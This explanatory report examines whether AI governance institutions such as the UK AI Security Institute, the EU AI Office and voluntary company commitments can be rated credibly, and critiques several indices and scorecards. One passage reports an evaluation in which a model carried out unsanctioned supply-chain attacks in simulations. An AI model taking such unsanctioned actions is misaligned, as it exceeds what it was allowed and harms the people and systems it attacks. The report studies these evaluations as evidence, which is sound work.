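# Can the Effectiveness of AI Governance Institutions Be Measured Credibly?

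## What does it mean to call an AI governance institution effective?

An AI governance institution is an organisation or standing arrangement that makes, applies or checks rules for artificial intelligence. Examples include regulators that can fine companies, government laboratories that test AI models, committees that write technical standards, meetings of heads of government, and sets of public promises by companies. Most of these institutions are only a few years old, but researchers, officials and journalists have already begun to rate them. They usually rate them for strength, influence or effectiveness, and often use the three words almost interchangeably.

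An institution's strength, influence and effectiveness are different things. Its strength is its formal powers and its capacity (staff, money, expertise and access), whether or not it uses them. Its influence is how much others act differently because of it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the outcome it exists to change, compared with what would have happened without it.

### The kinds of institution

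A regulator applies binding rules. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose models, and the Act as adopted provides for fines. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) compared six members of an international network of AI safety institutes and found that only the EU's had regulatory powers. Britain has no counterpart. Many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

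A safety institute tests models and advises a government. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is not a regulator, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies can adopt and that laws can refer to. For example, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Industry bodies do related work for their members. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Companies also make voluntary commitments directly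 to governments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, several agreed to help define the point at which a model's risks become severe.

International forums bring governments together. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Scientific panels supply such forums with evidence. More than 100 independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, which came out in February 2026 with the backing of over 30 countries, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

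### Who wants ratings

Finance ministries can use judgments of effectiveness when they decide how much to fund an institution. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, the government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million. Legislators have to decide whether such an institute needs statutory powers. On 13 October, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry and questioned four large AI companies on how they work with the institute. The press raises the question of effectiveness more bluntly. Below the headline of *The UK's AI Security Institute*, in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the body was "still fit for purpose".

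Governments without an institute want to know which existing one to copy, and ten other countries have already set up bodies similar to the UK's. Developers also choose which institutes to work with, and some told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work.

One score could hardly serve all of these people. The Treasury needs to know what another £120 million would add to what the institute already achieves, while a legislator needs to know what a legal power would add to voluntary cooperation. A foreign government needs some reason to think the British result would hold in its own country.

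### From budget to harm

A rating may be measuring any of six things.

| What a rating may measure | The question behind it | Where an answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | What may the institution lawfully compel or forbid? | Statutes and mandates |
| Capacity | What money, staff, expertise and access does it have? | Accounts, staff numbers, access agreements |
| Activity | What has it done? | Published tests, decisions, fines |
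| Influence | What do others do differently because of it? | A comparison with what they would have done anyway |
| Compliance | Do others do what the rules or promises require? | Inspections, audits, disclosures |
| Effect on harm | Is there less harm than there would otherwise have been? | A comparison with a world without the institution |

The table could be read as a chain in which powers and money produce tests, tests lead developers to make changes, and those changes reduce harm. The UK AI Security Institute is a good case for examining this chain because it has ample capacity and almost no formal power.

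Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. It has nevertheless tested more than 30 advanced models and reached access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). A rating based only on legal powers would miss both the testing and the agreements.

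Capacity does not guarantee activity either. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Yet in 2024, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*, the institute could not test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, an interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days. A score based on budget and headcount would not have changed during those 17 days, even though the institute had lost the access its main work depends on.

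The evidence that testing leads developers to make changes is thin and mixed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) claims that the institute's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". Consistent with this claim, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that safeguards had become much harder to break from one model to another, although testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Developers also have other reasons to improve safeguards, including their reputation and their own internal testing, so the improvement cannot simply be attributed to the institute.

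A case on the other side comes from the House of Lords. In June 2026 a peer said that the institute had found weaknesses in a model's safeguards before launch and that the developer had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of parliamentary debates. If the peer was right, the institute had the staff, the access and the finding, and the release went ahead anyway. (One speaker's account leaves open how serious the weaknesses were and whether the developer repaired some of them.)

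Counting tests can also mislead in a simpler way. On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. The evaluation is useful, but it would raise a rating based on activity even though it found that a model was behaving worse.

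Even if developers fix everything the testers find, a good deal of harm might remain. Attackers can turn to a different model, and firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee singled out Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as hard to control after release. The fixes may also fall short. The institute warned in a letter to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

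On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. By then the institute had been promised more money and had tested more models than ever. The figure doesn't show whether the institute succeeded or failed, because organisations may have become better at spotting AI in an attack, or readier to report one, and there might have been still more attacks without the institute's work.

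### Dahl's definition and the missing comparison

In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a claim that a safety institute influenced a developer is also a claim about the counterfactual, which is how the developer would have behaved if the institute had not existed or had not acted. The counterfactual cannot be observed.

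The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to inform government, and its letter to the prime minister shows how hard it can be to tell whether it has influenced him. The institute's directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 29 November. The next day, Burnham read passages from it to MPs and set out four principles for AI, covering human control, transparency, independent verification and public benefit. He had already said in September that AI would go to the top of Britain's G20 agenda, so the letter cannot have put it there, and he also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The letter may have changed the timing or tone of what he said, or it may have given him a good quotation for a speech he was going to make anyway. We would need to know what he would have said on 30 November without the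 letter to tell which.

Effectiveness has the same structure, with harm in place of behaviour. Write H₁ for the harm that occurred and H₀ for the harm that would have occurred without the institution. The institution's effect is H₀ − H₁, but only H₁ is recorded. Suppose a country has 20 serious AI incidents in one year, founds an institute, and has 40 the next year. If there would have been 70 without the institute, it prevented 30. If there would have been 40, it prevented none, and if there would have been 35, it caused 5 more. The recorded doubling is compatible with all three cases. Researchers have methods for estimating H₀, but these work best with many comparable cases, and there are few AI governance institutions.

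To call an institute that tests AI models effective is to claim that, without its tests, the developer would have left a weakness in place and somebody would then have used it to do damage. Either part of this claim can be false while the other is true.

Measuring an institution's strength requires no such comparison, because anyone can read its powers in a statute and its budget in its accounts. This probably explains why ratings so often rely on powers and budgets. Compliance can also be checked against records, at least in principle, so people easily mistake it for influence. If a rule requires only what companies already do, they will comply fully even though the rule has not changed their behavior.

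A measure can also miss influence that exists. A regulator that never issues a fine may be neglecting enforcement, or companies may be obeying the rules because they fear its fines. The count of fines is zero in both cases. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a related objection to Dahl in 1962, arguing that power also works by keeping matters from coming up for decision. An industry body that kept a bill on compulsory testing from reaching a vote would have had great influence, but a study of votes would miss it.

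### The vocabulary of measurement

An indicator is an observable fact or judgement used as a proxy for something that can't be observed directly. For example, a rater might use the number of models an institute has tested as an indicator of how closely it watches the industry. Perception measures are indicators based on what experts or the public believe about an institution. Outcome measures are based on recorded events, such as the cyberattack reports that Burnham cited.

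A composite index combines several indicators into a single score, for example a mark out of 100 based on an institute's budget, legal powers and number of tests. The index multiplies each indicator by a number, called a weight, before combining them. An index that gives legal powers a weight of 0.6 and budget a weight of 0.1 will probably rank the EU AI Office above the UK institute, and swapping the two weights may reverse the order.

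Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. If one expert gives the EU AI Office's powers 8 out of 10 and another gives them 3, the ratings are unreliable. Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what it is supposed to measure. A ranking of safety institutes by "effectiveness" that counts only their staff has little validity, even if the count is accurate.

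A measure can be reliable without being valid. DSIT places the AI Security Institute's work under an outcome it calls "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome is the percentage of British adults who report encountering potentially harmful online content or behaviour in a four-week period. A well-run survey can measure that percentage quite reliably, but it could stay the same whether the institute prevented a serious attack or missed one. DSIT does not offer the figure as a score for the institute, and anyone who used it that way would learn almost nothing about the institute.

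Published verdicts can have a milder form of the same problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective" because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities, safety organisations use its evaluation software, it has drawn technical talent into government, and other countries have set up similar bodies. These are real achievements, but on the definitions above they are evidence of activity, capacity and influence on other institutions. They do not show whether harm is lower as a result.

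### Institutions with different jobs

What counts as effective depends on an institution's role, so even a rater with perfect data would have to decide what to compare. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, a paper on how to build AI governance institutions, separated four roles: coordinating the work of others, analysing, developing, and investigating. For international bodies, the literature review *International AI Institutions* lists seven models, including building scientific consensus, enforcing standards, and distributing the benefits of the technology. A standards committee does well if companies adopt its text and change their practice, and a scientific panel does well if governments come to share a sound view of the risks. Finding fewer breaches over time is a good sign for a regulator, provided it is still looking hard, but a testing institute that finds fewer weaknesses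 may have tested better models or lost its best testers.

The Centre for Future Generations ran into this difficulty in 2024 when comparing the early progress of the British institute and the EU AI Office. The British institute published its first progress report 81 days after its founding, by which time it had recruited well-known researchers. More than 104 days after its launch, the EU AI Office had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. That would be a poor start for a research laboratory, but it is a much weaker guide to how well the Office would enforce a law. The think tank concluded that the Office was not really a safety institute and might do better to concentrate on enforcement.

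In principle, the two could be compared by how much harm each prevents. But the Office would prevent harm by changing what companies do under threat of a fine, and the institute by giving companies and ministers new information. Comparing them would take a separate estimate of H₀ for each, and the harms might differ in kind. No indicator can settle how many deepfake victims spared are worth one averted attack on a power grid, because that is a value judgement.

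## How have AI governance institutions been rated by influence and strength?

Most published AI governance scores are for countries. Few people have tried to rate individual institutions, perhaps because a regulator and a testing laboratory do such different jobs. Existing ratings are mostly judgments of an institution's design or guesses about how much it matters, and none has solid evidence of what would have happened without the institution.

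### Six arrangements and one analyst

The most careful attempt is *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026), in which Tony Rost alone rated six governance arrangements on each of six dimensions. Rost directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland, Oregon, which studies how people might govern AI systems more capable than themselves, and he declares this role as a competing interest.

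The arrangements are the use of risk-scoring software in American criminal sentencing, the regulation of machine-learning medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU AI Act, the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UK AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of the leading AI developers. Rost included the nuclear agency, which does not govern AI, because people often propose it as a model for AI governance.

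He took the dimensions from political theory and turned each into a question with four possible answers. An arrangement is "strong" on a dimension if working institutions meet its requirements, and "adequate" if the gaps are minor. It is "strained" if it meets the requirements only partly and cannot close the gap without reform, and "failing" if it does not meet the core requirements and has no way to.

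| Dimension | Question | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could those bound by its decisions reasonably accept the reasons given? | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what happens, demand an explanation and impose consequences? | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, limit or halt the AI system? | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
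| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement hold up if one part fails? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost calls the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised AI law in the world, yet he rates its legitimacy only as strained. This is partly because the law leaves European standards bodies, which have no comparable democratic mandate, to turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications. He marks its accountability down because most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and only three of the 27 member states had designated both required national authorities by early 2025. On non-domination, he points out that civil society groups cannot get the data they need to audit high-risk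 systems.

The Act does better on corrigibility because authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market, but most national enforcement bodies lack the capacity to use that power. Its subsidiarity is adequate because member states have wide discretion. Spain created a central AI agency, while Finland spread the work across existing regulators. The Act's resilience is adequate because many bodies share the work and some might cover for others, though most were not yet operating.

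Rost considers corrigibility the UK institute's clearest failure because it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. Its legitimacy is strained because ministers created it without legislation and later narrowed its remit to security, leaving out bias and discrimination. The lack of a statute also weakens its resilience, since nothing would replace the institute if it lost political support. Non-domination is strained because developers are free to withdraw cooperation. On accountability, Rost credits the institute for its published evaluations, its open-source testing software and the scrutiny it receives from Parliament. He rates subsidiarity as adequate because the institute shares its tools with other countries.

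Four of the six ratings for the voluntary commitments are "failing". The developers write the commitments, test themselves against them and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers saw as a weakening, no outside body could object or demand a justification. Competition gives developers a constant reason to break the commitments, because a rival that spends less on safety can undercut a company that keeps them. The rating for corrigibility is "strained" because several developers have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests.

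Events since April fit part of this assessment. The UK institute temporarily lost access to new American models in September, but the developers acted at the White House's request, whereas Rost had mainly feared that they would do so by choice.

### Where Rost's ratings could change

Rost gives the rule and the evidence for each rating, so readers can check them, and some do not hold up well. Under his rule for accountability, an arrangement is "failing" if nobody can impose consequences. He rated the FDA "strong" because it can hold the makers of medical devices to account by ordering recalls and withdrawing a product's authorisation. He rated the UK institute "adequate", but there he mostly considered whether Parliament and the public can hold the institute itself to account. If he had considered whether the institute can hold AI developers to account, his own rule would apparently have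 made it "failing". The two ratings therefore concern different questions and are not points on one scale.

The corrigibility ratings have a similar problem. Rost rates the voluntary commitments "strained", one step above the UK institute's "failing", because developers can correct their own models. But the institute tests models from many of the same developers, who can still correct them afterwards. It is hard to see why adding an outside tester should lower the rating. Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably argue for "failing" on the commitments too.

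The four words also lose a lot of detail. The EU AI Act and the American use of sentencing software have identical ratings on all six dimensions, although one is a law covering 27 countries and the other is a patchwork of state practices around a statistical tool. Rost gives quite different reasons for the two sets of ratings, but anyone who read only the ratings would think the two arrangements were equally good in the same ways.

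Rost lists three ratings as borderline, including the EU AI Act's ratings for subsidiarity and resilience. As published, the Act has three ratings of "strained" or worse and the UK institute has four. If a second analyst lowered both of the Act's borderline ratings by one step, the Act would have five. So which of the two looks weaker depends on judgements that Rost says another analyst could reasonably reverse.

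His broader finding, that governance may come under more strain as AI becomes more capable, rests on the same kind of count. If the nuclear agency is left out and the other cases are ordered by how far the AI outstrips its overseers, the number of strained or failing ratings is three for sentencing software, one for the FDA, three for the EU, four for the UK institute and six for the voluntary commitments. The rise is uneven, and he acknowledges that it depends heavily on the voluntary commitments. It may also simply reflect that the most capable systems happen to have the youngest institutions. The FDA has been regulating since 1906, while the voluntary commitments began in 2023, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of age from that of capability.

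Rost offers his patterns as hypotheses, and he left out China because he could not read its regulations in Chinese. He designed the six dimensions for the extreme case of superintelligent AI, so they may miss ordinary problems such as market concentration. He describes his ratings as judgements of design rather than performance, although his evidence on the EU includes delays in implementing the law. Above all, he says that independent analysts need to repeat the ratings to show how closely they agree, as V-Dem, a large project that scores countries' democracy, does with its many experts.

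Even if other analysts confirmed all 36 ratings, the ratings would measure something close to strength, along with several qualities that people may value for their own sake. For example, a citizen may want a right to challenge a decision even if that right does not reduce harm. The ratings do not measure whether the UK institute's tests have made any model safer.

### Power as a number

The Longterm Wiki, a website about the long-term future with a focus on AI, scores actors' influence in its *Actor Power Scorecard* (April 2026). Each score is the likelihood of an effect, from 0 to 1, multiplied by its magnitude, from 1 to 5, so a likelihood of 0.5 and a magnitude of 4 would give 2.0. The calculation resembles an expected value.

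Language models write the whole site, at a cost of about $3 to $6 for a basic page. Its maker calls it early and experimental, and warns that any percentage or letter grade without a citation may well be a guess by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The scorecard isn't a serious index, but its faults are easy to see, and some could also occur in a more respectable one.

The scores contradict one another. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Five months later, the scorecard listed both names, with scores of 2.40 and 2.55 for Open Philanthropy in different tables and 1.10 for Coefficient Giving. Its list of the five highest-scoring actors also omits four that scored higher than some of those included.

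The scorecard also places the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has closed, above the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank that is still operating. If the justification is that the institute's ideas have outlasted it and that Rost still cites its research agenda, then the scorecard mixes past influence with present influence, and a funder choosing whom to support today needs to know only present influence.

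A less obvious problem is that the scorecard multiplies magnitudes as though they were ordinary quantities, with a 4 exactly twice as large as a 2. The site describes its magnitude scale as roughly logarithmic, which means that each step multiplies the size of the effect instead of adding a fixed amount, as on the Richter scale for earthquakes.

Suppose that actor A has a likelihood of 0.40 and a magnitude of 3, and actor B has a likelihood of 0.70 and a magnitude of 2. The scorecard's formula gives

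- A: 0.40 × 3 = 1.20
- B: 0.70 × 2 = 1.40

so B ranks higher. Now suppose that each step of magnitude stands for a factor of ten. A magnitude of 2 then means 100 units of effect and a magnitude of 3 means 1,000, and the expected effects are

- A: 0.40 × 1,000 = 400
- B: 0.70 × 100 = 70

so A ranks higher, by a factor of almost six. The step need not be as large as ten for this to happen. A overtakes B whenever one step multiplies the effect by more than 0.70 ÷ 0.40, or 1.75.

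The distortion grows when actors are further apart on the magnitude scale. An actor with a likelihood of 0.2 and a magnitude of 5 scores 1.0, the same as an actor with a likelihood of 1 and a magnitude of 1. If each point of magnitude represents a tenfold increase, the first actor's expected effect is 2,000 times as large.

To fix the formula, the site would have to state how much one step of magnitude is worth and convert each magnitude into a quantity before multiplying. "Roughly logarithmic" doesn't give that number. The fix would also show how much the ranking depends on the magnitudes. If each step were worth a factor of ten, an actor with a likelihood above 0.1 would always rank above any actor one step lower. The ranking would then follow magnitude almost entirely, and the magnitudes might be a language model's guesses.

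The same difficulty arises with any scale that ranks things without fixing the distances between them, such as Rost's four words. He did not turn them into numbers, but a reader who scored them from 1 for "failing" to 4 for "strong" and took an average would be assuming that the step from failing to strained equals the step from adequate to strong.

The Longterm Wiki also grades types of AI governance from A to F, but it describes the counterfactuals behind those grades as speculative. This makes the effectiveness grades speculative too, which the letters alone do not show.

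### An index of power that nobody has built

The better plan for measuring influence has not been carried out. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to track how power shifts among the groups that shape AI. They start from Dahl's account of power as a relation between two parties and think it futile to look for a single number for an actor's total power.

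For each pair of actors, A and B, Kim and colleagues would describe A's power along several dimensions. Its bases are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or legal authority, and its means are the ways A uses them, such as passing a law. Its scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and its degree is how much A changes the probability that B takes a given action. They would also record what A gives up to exert influence and what B loses by refusing or complying.

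The degree of power comes closest to what this report calls influence. Suppose a developer would delay a risky release with probability 0.3 if a safety institute said nothing, and with probability 0.5 if the institute published a warning. The institute's degree of power over that decision is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Raters would have to estimate both probabilities, since they see only the one decision the developer makes.

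The proposal relies on expert judgement collected by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers send back a summary of the answers, and the experts may revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity should make it harder for a famous or powerful participant to sway the rest, which matters here because the experts would come from companies, universities, governments and civil society, and some of them hold power over others.

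In the first round, the Delphi panel would judge whether the idea of the index makes sense. In later rounds, it would decide which groups to include, which indicators to use, where the data should come from and who should publish the results. A separate team would still have to gather the data and produce the scores. Kim and colleagues would recruit the panel through existing contacts, then add people from groups with too few members on the panel, since contacts tend to resemble one another.

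They appear to have published neither Delphi results nor scores since the proposal came out in October 2025. Delphi studies can be run on a large scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports one with 272 AI experts, who judged how severe various risks were and who was responsible for addressing them, but did not rate institutions.

Even a finished index might provide little information about particular institutions. The proposal starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute would both be counted under "governments". The final version could divide the groups more finely, but it would then need many more entries. Each actor's power over every other actor needs an entry on every dimension, which means 12 relationships for four actors and 380 for 20.

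Indicators can also miss part of an actor's influence. Kim and colleagues accept, for example, that a count of press releases would not fully capture an actor's ability to decide which topics the media emphasise. Bachrach and Baratz's objection also applies, because an actor that keeps a proposal off the agenda may leave almost nothing to count.

### Ratings of rules and powers

Some researchers have rated the rules that institutions apply, or parts of the institutions. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, scored ten AI governance instruments as strong, partial or none on eight dimensions. They concluded that no existing instrument combines basic governance requirements, independently verified evidence of good outcomes, and a signal that buyers can recognise. They propose a system of independent certification that would supply all three. The finding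 may well be correct, but an instrument meant only to prevent harm would naturally score poorly on proof of benefit.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of the EU, the United States, China and the engineering body IEEE, includes a form for recording the features of each system. The researcher notes whether a method of enforcement, such as fines or audits, exists, then scores its strength from 1 to 5. Governance bodies get a similar score for independence. Two researchers will usually agree on whether a regulator can issue fines, since the answer is in the statute, but they may easily disagree on whether to score that power 3 or 4.

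One way to avoid that disagreement is to record institutions' powers without scoring them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, read the laws and official guidance of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. They identified 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Nine were dedicated AI regulators, and none of the safety institutes had enforcement powers. When the researchers could confirm that a body lacked a power, they recorded that too, so readers can tell it from a body whose powers they did not check.

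Anyone can check a record of this kind against the legal texts, which is a large advantage over a rating such as "strained" or 3 out of 5. But it measures only part of an institution's strength, and not its influence, so the UK institute's row would be nearly empty. Country ratings sometimes record even less about an institution. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, has one checklist item for whether a country has a national AI safety research institution or programme.

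### Reputation

Expert opinions on AI governance in general are easier to find than opinions on particular institutions. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal reported a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only 5 percent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI by 2035. Almost 70 percent expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by then. These forecasts cover institutions in general, so they don't show how experts would rate the EU AI Office against its counterparts.

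No current reputation ranking of AI policy think tanks seems to exist. The closest is RePEc's *Top 25% Think Tanks, as of January 2026* (2026), a general list based on publications rather than opinions. It uses a database of economics research and covers only works that registered authors have claimed as their own. A think tank whose staff write briefings for ministers or evaluate AI models could have considerable influence and barely appear.

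The list combines each think tank's ranks on many criteria by taking their harmonic mean, which strongly favours the best ranks. With just two criteria, a think tank ranked 1st on one and 100th on the other would average about 2 and place above one ranked 10th on both. A government can learn very little from the list about whose advice on AI has changed anything, though the method may be a sensible way to reward excellence in one kind of research output.

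## What do country rankings of AI governance measure?

Ratings of countries are more common than ratings of institutions, probably because they are easier to produce. Most governments have published a law, strategy or guideline on AI, so raters can ask the same questions everywhere and look up many of the answers.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, is one of the most detailed of these ratings. Its second edition, published in 2026, covers 135 countries and territories. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) set out the scoring rules in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, and Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*. A network of more than 160 people, most of them working on their own countries, looked for public evidence dating from November 2023 to September 2025. They assessed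 376 laws, strategies and guidelines and 828 government initiatives. Norway scored highest, with 75 points out of 100, and South Sudan lowest, with 4. The average was about 35.

The index has 38 indicators. Seventeen concern government policy on topics such as children's rights, safety and public procurement, and together they account for 60 percent of the weight. Five concern civil society organisations, fifteen describe general conditions in the country, such as the rule of law, and one records governments' misuse of AI.

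### Scoring one law

Each of the 17 policy indicators is worth up to 22 points, 16 for documents and 6 for initiatives. For the safety and security indicator, a hypothetical country might have a binding AI law, passed by its parliament after the government consulted outside groups. The law applies to every sector, to both government and companies, and covers all the themes on the researchers' list. But it names no enforcer and requires no monitoring, and the government has done nothing since.

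| What earns points | Maximum | The law on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 12 |
| Application across sectors | 1 | 1 |
| Consultation with outside groups | 1 | 1 |
| Provisions for putting it into practice | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage of the topic's themes | 1 | 1 |
| Government initiatives | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **15** |

The country gets 15 ÷ 22, or 68 out of 100, for a law that nobody applies.

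To score the single point for implementation, researchers check whether a strategy or policy provides for an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring, and average the four answers. For a law they check only the body and the monitoring. If parliament amended the imaginary law to name a regulator and require monitoring, the score would rise to 16 points, or 73 out of 100. This would happen even if the regulator never began work, because the point depends on the law's text.

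The type of document affects the score far more than whether it is binding. A draft earns 1 point, a guideline earns 7, and some non-binding documents earn 10 or 11. Making a document of the same type binding adds only one point, even though binding rules are what let a regulator punish anybody, and Adams and colleagues treat the lack of such rules as one of their main findings.

Evidence of action comes mostly from the initiatives, which earn two points each regardless of kind, with at most three counted per document. Suppose country A has the paper law described above and runs three training courses on it. It gets 15 + 6 = 21 points, or 95 out of 100. Country B has the same law with a regulator and monitoring written in, and the regulator audits companies. If the researchers count the regulator and its audits as two initiatives, B gets 16 + 4 = 20 points, or 91. Country A scores higher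 even though nobody enforces its law.

Adams and colleagues found that 70 countries had put some framework into practice through training courses and workshops, while only 28 had independent oversight bodies. A course and an oversight body each earn two points, although they warn that such courses are no substitute for lasting institutions.

Another rule can lower a country's score when it adds a document. When researchers record two documents on a topic, they average the two scores, on the assumption that the documents complement each other. A guideline can earn at most 9 points. If the country with the paper law added a top-scoring guideline on how to comply with it, its document score would fall from 15 to (15 + 9) ÷ 2 = 12, and its mark on the topic would fall from 68 to 55.

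### From a law to a country's score

A country with paper laws of this kind on all 17 topics would earn 0.6 × 68, or about 41 points, from those laws alone. This is more than the average country's total score.

Peru comes closest to the imaginary case. Adams and colleagues praise its Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM for creating enforceable obligations on 13 of the index's topics, more than any other country in the Global South has. The official gazette published the decree on 9 September 2025, three weeks before the evidence period closed. Peru averaged 48 on the policy indicators, compared with 28 across all countries. The decree may turn out to be excellent, but it can hardly have changed what companies or officials did in three weeks.

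European law produces a larger version of the same effect. On ten topics, the researchers counted three EU laws, including the AI Act, as binding national rules in each of the 21 EU countries they assessed. Those ten include all four policy topics under "Trust and Safety" but none of the three under "AI Use in Public Service". Lithuania scored 75 on trust and safety and 28 on public service, and Croatia scored 69 and 22. Both countries do fairly well on the general conditions that also count toward these scores, but a good part of the difference must come from laws that EU institutions adopted for all members. Rost found that by early 2025 few member states had even designated the national authorities that the AI Act requires.

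Adams and colleagues measure how often countries act on their documents, and report this separately from the scores. Where a country had a document on a topic, they found evidence of any implementation in 55 percent of cases, and in 45 percent in the Global South. Transparency was the most widely covered topic, with documents in 58 percent of countries, but in 60 percent of those countries they found no evidence that the rules were in use. These percentages are more informative than the overall score, although a law may count as implemented because of a single workshop. They measure activity, not whether companies comply.

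Individual institutions barely affect a country's score in such an index. If the researchers counted the UK AI Security Institute once, as an initiative on safety and security, it would add two points out of 22 on one of the four policy topics in one of five dimensions, or about 0.27 points out of 100 on Britain's national score. It would add the same amount whether it had tested three models or 30, and nothing if Britain already had three other initiatives under the same document. The EU AI Office probably adds nothing to any country's score, since the researchers looked for implementation only at national level.

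Adeleke and colleagues write that their index "does not directly assess the effectiveness of these measures" and does not measure the effects of AI systems on human rights or social outcomes.

### Marks off for misuse

The index also penalizes governments that misuse AI themselves, for instance through mass facial recognition, social scoring or discriminatory welfare systems. Researchers could record at most one case in each of seven categories. One case reduces a country's final score by 4 percent, two by 7 percent, three by 9 percent, and four or more by 10 percent. Thirty-five countries lost points, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

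The Netherlands had the highest average across the five dimensions, 77.2, but the full 10 percent penalty lowered its score to 69.5 and put it in fifth place. Norway, which had no documented case, ranked first with 75.3.

Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, lost only 4 percent, as did Saudi Arabia. This doesn't show that the Dutch government misuses AI more widely than either. The researchers could record only what was public, and the Netherlands has an open-government law, a public register of government algorithms, and a press that is free to investigate them. A government that misuses AI in four of the seven categories would lose 10 percent if journalists exposed all four, while one that misuses it in all seven would lose only 4 percent if journalists exposed just one.

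Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may suffer from "detection bias". They answer that collecting the evidence is feasible because they found cases in a wide range of countries. The list includes closed states, and China lost the full 10 percent. But finding some cases in closed countries doesn't show that researchers find as large a share there as in open ones. Part of the difference between countries may also be real, because richer governments probably buy more AI systems. Nobody can separate the two explanations without an estimate of how many cases remain hidden.

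Because the penalty is a percentage, it also takes more points from countries that otherwise score well. The Netherlands lost 7.7 points, China 4.8 and Myanmar 0.5. Since each category counts once, a single facial-recognition trial can bring the same penalty as a nationwide system. Adams and colleagues concede that the penalty may not reflect the scale or severity of misuse, and that a country committing serious violations can still score fairly well.

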